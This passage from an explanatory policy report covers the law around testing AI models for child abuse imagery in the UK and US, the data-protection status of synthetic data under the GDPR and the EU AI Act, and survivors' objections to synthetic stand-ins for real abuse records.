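The Act also makes it a crime to create, possess or supply a tool designed for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in the August 2026 text of the Act. Its defences cover the intelligence services, Ofcom, and work to prevent or investigate crime. A safety researcher could try to use the crime prevention defence, but would have to prove it after being charged, whereas an authorisation would protect them in advance.

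BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners wanted the government to do more. Section 111 permits testing but doesn't require it, so a developer could choose not to test. Even if a developer tests carefully and 300 independent attempts all fail to produce an illegal image, the true success rate could still be about 1%, which would mean many illegal images from a popular service.

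### US proposals

The United States has no federal protection for companies or researchers who test whether a model can create child abuse images, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. The article discusses a legal safe harbour that would protect testers who follow set rules. In it, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, argues that the law should encourage companies to make widely used models as safe as possible.

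Two bills deal with related problems but would not create this protection:

- The PROACTIV AI Data Act concerns abuse images in training data. Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim presented it as a way to stop AI platforms from unintentionally enabling new abuse images, as Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training* reports. Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* (2025) describes a voluntary framework, support for research and limited protection from liability. It warns of privacy intrusions and weaker accountability if few companies take part.
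- The Safe Cloud Storage Act would protect approved cloud companies that store abuse images for police and prosecutors, according to BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The Senate passed it on 20 May 2026. The House received it the next day and took no further action in the record kept by Congress Docket.

Any bill that doesn't become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

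### When synthetic data is personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, even if the record is labelled synthetic. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time needed and the available technology. As AI agents get cheaper and better at identifying people, a record that once counted as anonymous may become personal data.

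If the charity that received Marta's message about her brother Tom replaces her name but keeps a list linking the new name to hers, the altered message is still personal data in the charity's hands. If it rewrites the message and deletes the original, the new version's status depends on whether anyone could still reasonably identify her, and Tom's knowledge of the events may matter. A freely generated message about nobody in particular would normally fall outside data protection law. But if the model invented a story about a real, identifiable person, the story would be personal data even though it was false.

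In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data can be personal for an organisation that holds the key, but not necessarily for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. Data that a charity sends to a researcher could therefore be anonymous to the researcher, while the charity still has legal duties towards the people described.

Making stand-ins from real records is itself a use of personal data, so the charity needs a legal basis for it even if the results are anonymous. The rules are stricter for information about health, sex life, ethnicity, religion or political opinions, which safety datasets often contain. A message about suicidal thoughts, for example, will usually count as health data.

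The model that generates synthetic records may also contain personal data. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's privacy regulators, said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant. A developer who publishes both the synthetic records and the model therefore has to assess both, and membership inference tests suggest that the model usually reveals more than the records do.

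### The EU exception for correcting bias

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk AI systems use especially sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. Article 10(5) allows this only if developers can't find and correct the bias effectively with other data, "including synthetic or anonymised data". Developers must also control and record who has access, keep the data from other parties, delete it once the bias is corrected, and document why it was necessary.

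This could apply when hate speech has been rewritten, because the new version often no longer mentions the group under attack. A developer who had only rewritten posts could not properly measure whether a detector missed abuse of disabled people, for instance. But proving that the rewritten posts are inadequate may require comparing them with real ones. A sensible approach would be to try synthetic data first, record which groups or cases are missing, and use only enough real data to measure the gap. The ban on passing the real data to other parties also makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's conclusion.

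The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary content moderation, so many abuse detectors fall outside this exception. Their developers can still use sensitive data if they have another legal basis under the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and models, while keeping the condition about synthetic and anonymised data. Negotiations continued into 2026, so developers need to check the current text before relying on the exception.

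### Objections to release and to replacement

In a survey that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection published in 2017, nearly 70% of responding survivors worried about being recognised by someone who had seen images of their abuse. The Phoenix 11, a group of survivors whose abuse images circulated online, has campaigned for companies to detect and remove such material. Hash matching addresses both concerns better than sharing the images would, because a platform can search for known images without giving its staff a collection to view.

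Privacy regulators have been more cautious about detection. In 2022 the European Data Protection Board and the EU's data protection supervisor criticised a proposal that could have required companies to scan private messages. They warned that software for finding new abuse images and grooming makes errors and intrudes on innocent people's privacy. Survivors who want more detection and regulators who oppose general scanning disagree about how much intrusion is acceptable. More realistic training data could reduce false accusations, but it can't settle that disagreement.

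Replacing abuse images with synthetic ones can also harm the people in the originals. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), models optimised to generate abuse images often produce the likenesses of real children. Kerry Smith, chief executive of the IWF, a charity, says that such tools let criminals victimise survivors again "with just a few clicks". Smith was describing criminals, but a researcher who trained a generator on abuse images could also reproduce these children's faces, and few survivors are likely to accept that as protection.

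The UK's Information Commissioner's Office says in its guidance on privacy technology that the more closely synthetic data imitates real data, the more useful it is, but the more likely it is to reveal something about a real person. An organisation that asks survivors for their accounts could explain this risk and request separate permission for research access, publication, the creation of synthetic versions and commercial use. Someone might agree to help train a crisis detector but refuse to let a company generate many artificial stories from their own.
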